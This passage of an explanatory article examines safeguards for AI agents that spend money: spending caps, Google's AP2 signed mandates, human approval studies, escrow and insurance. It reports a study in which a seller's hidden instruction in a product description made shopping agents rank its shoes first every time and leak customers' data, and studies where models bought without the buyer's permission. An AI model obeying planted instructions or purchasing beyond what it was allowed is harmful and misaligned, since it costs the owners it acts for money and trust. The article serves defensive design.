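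A spending cap may also fail to prevent losses from bad trades. Suppose the agent swaps $10,000 in digital dollars for a token that it could sell for only $500. The café owner has lost $9,500, but a cap that covers only payments to other people may not count the swap, because the agent has bought something for its own wallet. If the cap does count swaps, she can still lose up to $200 a day on them. A further rule could reject any trade that returns less than, say, 98% of the value given up, but the software needs a trustworthy price to apply it.

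A dollar cap on spending in other currencies also depends on outside prices. If a price service switches units and makes a token look 100 times cheaper than it is, an agent with a $200 cap can send tokens worth $20,000. A limit on the number of tokens avoids this problem, though the owner has to adjust it as prices move.

A spending cap on the owner's account does not limit an agent's use of money from a stranger's wallet, which OpenAI's research agent used. It also does not limit what an agent reveals about its owner.

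### Google's signed mandates

The controls so far limit how much an agent spends and whom it pays, but do little to limit what it buys. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to cover that too, using mandates, which are cryptographically signed records of what a buyer has authorised an agent to purchase. Google has donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, and has released version 0.2, which lets agents pay while the buyer is away. The FIDO Alliance says members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group developing the payment specifications.

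Version 0.2 has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while a payment mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. Either kind can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorising a particular one.

Suppose the café owner wants a coffee grinder for under $300 and expects the price to drop overnight. Following AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go like this:

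1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate, naming acceptable grinders and shops, and an open payment mandate with the price limit.
2. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in her banking app that no language model controls, shows her both drafts. She approves them with a fingerprint, and the app signs them.
3. Overnight, the agent finds a grinder and fills a cart. The shop signs the cart's contents.
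4. The agent signs closed mandates for this cart with its own key. Each contains a hash, a short code calculated from the cart, so nobody can swap the goods afterwards without breaking the link.
5. The credential provider, which looks after her card details, checks the payment mandates and issues a token for this payment.
6. The shop checks the cart against the checkout mandates and charges the token through its payment processor, which checks that the payment belongs to this cart. The agent receives signed receipts.

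If the café owner stays to watch, she approves the finished cart herself, so the open mandates are unnecessary. If a shop is unsure whether a purchase meets her conditions, it can send the agent back to get her approval.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a "potential attacker" and requires ordinary code to do the checking, even at a company that uses a language model for other work. This resembles the reference monitor described earlier, except that several companies share the checking.

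AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the conditions an open mandate can contain, including permitted goods and sellers, a price range, a total budget, and how often and on which dates the agent may pay. Its example mandate expires after an hour. A budget for repeated payments works only if the companies checking the mandate keep track of earlier payments, since each new mandate could otherwise look like the first.

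The credential provider sees the payment mandates and checks the payee and the price. The shop checks the list of permitted goods, and a dishonest shop has little reason to enforce that list against itself. The signed records would help the café owner prove her case in a dispute, but by then she would already have paid.

AP2 does not remove the danger of mixed units either. Its payment amounts are in whole cents, but a sample cart in the documentation gives a price as 199.0 dollars. Software that copied 199 into the payment amount without converting it would authorise $1.99. An upper price limit would catch the reverse mistake, in which the agent reads 19,900 cents as dollars and authorises $19,900.

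### A valid signature on a bad choice

A mandate can prove what the café owner approved, but an attacker may have influenced the agent before it showed her anything. *Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tested this in January 2026 on an earlier version of AP2, which had separate mandates for the buyer's intention, the cart and the payment.

The researchers built a shopping system from four agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The buyer always asked for basketball shoes for outdoor use. In the main attack, a dishonest seller hid an instruction in a product description, telling the agent to rank that product first. They ran the system ten times without the instruction and ten times with it.

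The attacker's shoes ranked first all ten times with the instruction and never without it. In six cases, the ranking clearly contradicted something the buyer wanted, such as a particular brand. In the other four, the shoes partly fitted the request, so it is less clear how much damage the instruction did.

"Success" here means that the shoes topped the list. The buyer still had to approve the cart and the payment, and the study did not measure how many people would do so. If the buyer accepted the recommendation, every signature would be valid, and AP2 would correctly record that the buyer had approved shoes the attacker chose. Stronger cryptography would not fix this, because nobody altered the order after it was signed.

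Ten trials is also a small sample, and the study used only one model and one shopping request. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Still, the gap between zero and ten successes is too large to be luck.

In a second attack, a dishonest user asked for other customers' stored details. The agents revealed them in two of ten trials and partly attempted to in three more. Version 0.2 requires the credential provider to use ordinary code to verify that an agent may use a payment method. A company that let a language model accept a claimed identity would therefore probably be breaking the current rules.

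The version 0.2 limits would help against the shoe attack in some cases. If an open mandate named two acceptable models of shoe, an honest shop would reject a cart containing any other model. But the attacker's pair might qualify under a mandate for any "basketball shoes under $200". The agent also drafts the conditions, so a buyer who signs without reading them could approve a list that already includes the attacker's product.

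### How well people approve

When the signature cannot reveal a bad choice, much depends on the person who approves the choice. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions involving purchases, messages, deletions and private information. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for.

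One group approved or refused every action. A model reviewed the actions for the second group. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

The rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted activity, 20 percentage points less than approving each action and about 15 points less than the model's review. The main reason is that participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" and then approved unwanted actions when asked. They had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group.

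The 35 people in the group faced 245 unwanted actions in all, so about 60% went through. The 20-point difference implies that roughly 40% went through when people approved every action. No real money was at stake, and people may be more careful with their own. But a person with a real wallet will also face approval requests for months and is likely to get bored.

Owners can't rely on approval alone, but it works better when they get few requests and each includes the facts they need to decide. For example, "Pay $400 to a new recipient? You usually pay $4 for data" is easier to judge than "Approve payment?"

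### When an agent should ask

Asking less often is safe only if the agent asks at the right times. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan measured this in *Preference Is Not Permission* in October 2026. They wrote 270 shopping cases about clothes and hotels, varying details such as the price, the return policy and how much the agent knew about the product. Fifteen people played the buyer and chose, for each case they saw, whether the agent should buy without asking, ask first or not buy.

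The researchers then gave the cases to 16 models. When people had withheld permission to buy automatically, the models bought anyway between 39% of the time (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 87% of the time (Qwen3-Next-80B).

These rates partly reflect the instructions. The models were told that the buyer wanted a completed purchase and did not want questions unless truly necessary. With a more cautious instruction, the models made far fewer purchases without permission, but they also held back from many purchases that people would have allowed.

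When a model bought a product despite missing or contradictory details, it had itself marked the evidence as inadequate 60% of the time. A stated price limit worked much better. When an item cost 20% more than the buyer's limit, the models bought it in only 0.4% of cases. A limit in the instructions therefore helps, but the test included no attacker and no faulty software.

Shimizu and colleagues also turned each person's choices into a short written policy, which they added to the model's instructions. The policies had rules such as asking before buying an item that could not be returned.

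| Average across the 16 models, unless stated | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bought without permission (range across models) | 39–87% | 11–48% |
| Asked first | 4% | 32% |
| Failed to buy when the person would have allowed it | 15% | 36% |

The policy cut unauthorised purchases by 35 percentage points on average and reduced them for every model. It also made approval requests eight times as frequent and more than doubled the number of missed purchases that the person would have allowed. The extra requests are not necessarily excessive, since people chose "ask first" in half of the cases.

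The reductions are probably optimistic. The researchers tested each policy on the same cases they had used to derive it from a person's answers, so it fitted those cases unusually well. Yan's participants, who had to write their own rules, did much worse. The buyers were also playing a role, and they often disagreed with each other, so no single default will suit everyone. Even when the product suited the buyer, the evidence was complete and the buyer could return it, buyers withheld permission to buy automatically in 37 of 63 answers.

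The policy was still text that the model could fail to follow. Even with the policy, Qwen3-Next-80B made the purchase in 48% of the cases where people had withheld permission. Ordinary code outside the model could enforce some of the policy's rules, such as asking before any non-returnable purchase, if the shop supplied reliable information about returns. Such code could not easily judge whether a hotel review was enough to settle a guest's worry about noise.

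Shimizu and colleagues tried a second, cheaper model that checked the evidence before each purchase. It stopped every purchase with weak evidence and produced 181 questions, compared with 657 under a rule of always asking. The evidence was short and artificial, though. A seller who can fool the first model may also be able to fool the second, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same objection to using a language model as the reference monitor.

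### Escrow and underwriting

Some losses will occur even when every payment follows the rules. A permitted seller can deliver bad data at a normal price, and an owner can approve the wrong bill. Escrow and underwriting can change who pays for these mistakes, but they do not prevent them.

In escrow, a third party holds the buyer's money and releases it to the seller once the seller meets an agreed condition. This would help with x402, where the buyer normally pays before the data arrives. If the café owner's $4 goes into escrow and the file doesn't arrive, she gets her money back even if the seller doesn't cooperate.

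The hard part is choosing the condition for releasing the money. A program can check that a file arrived and contains 30 daily prices, but it may not detect that they are in dollars per pound instead of per kilo. The fake licence site would have passed a simple delivery check, because it did produce a key. If the agent confirms delivery, whoever fooled it into buying can also fool it into releasing the money. A human reviewer would do better but might cost more than the $4 in dispute, so escrow suits larger purchases. It would not have helped Lobstar, which expected nothing in return for the money it was giving away.

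In underwriting, an insurer or payment company agrees to cover certain losses for a fee. A cap makes the fee easier to set. Suppose an owner has a 2% chance each year of one incident, and the cap and weekly checks limit the loss to $1,400. The expected loss is at most $28 a year, and the insurer would charge somewhat more to cover its costs. If the owner could lose $10,000 without the cap, the expected loss would be up to $200 a year.

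The 2% is invented, and an insurer would struggle to find a real figure because few owners report losses and tests with known attacks are weak evidence about new ones. A customer with full cover may also stop checking the records, so the insurer might make her pay the first $100 of any loss.

A bigger problem is that many agents can fail at once. Thousands of them may use the same model, so one faulty update or successful injection could affect them all in the same week, whereas house fires in different towns are mostly unrelated. If 10,000 customers each lost $1,400, the insurer would owe $14 million at once, although it expected to pay $280,000 in a year. It could limit its total payout for any single cause, but each customer would then be covered for less when a failure affected many of them.
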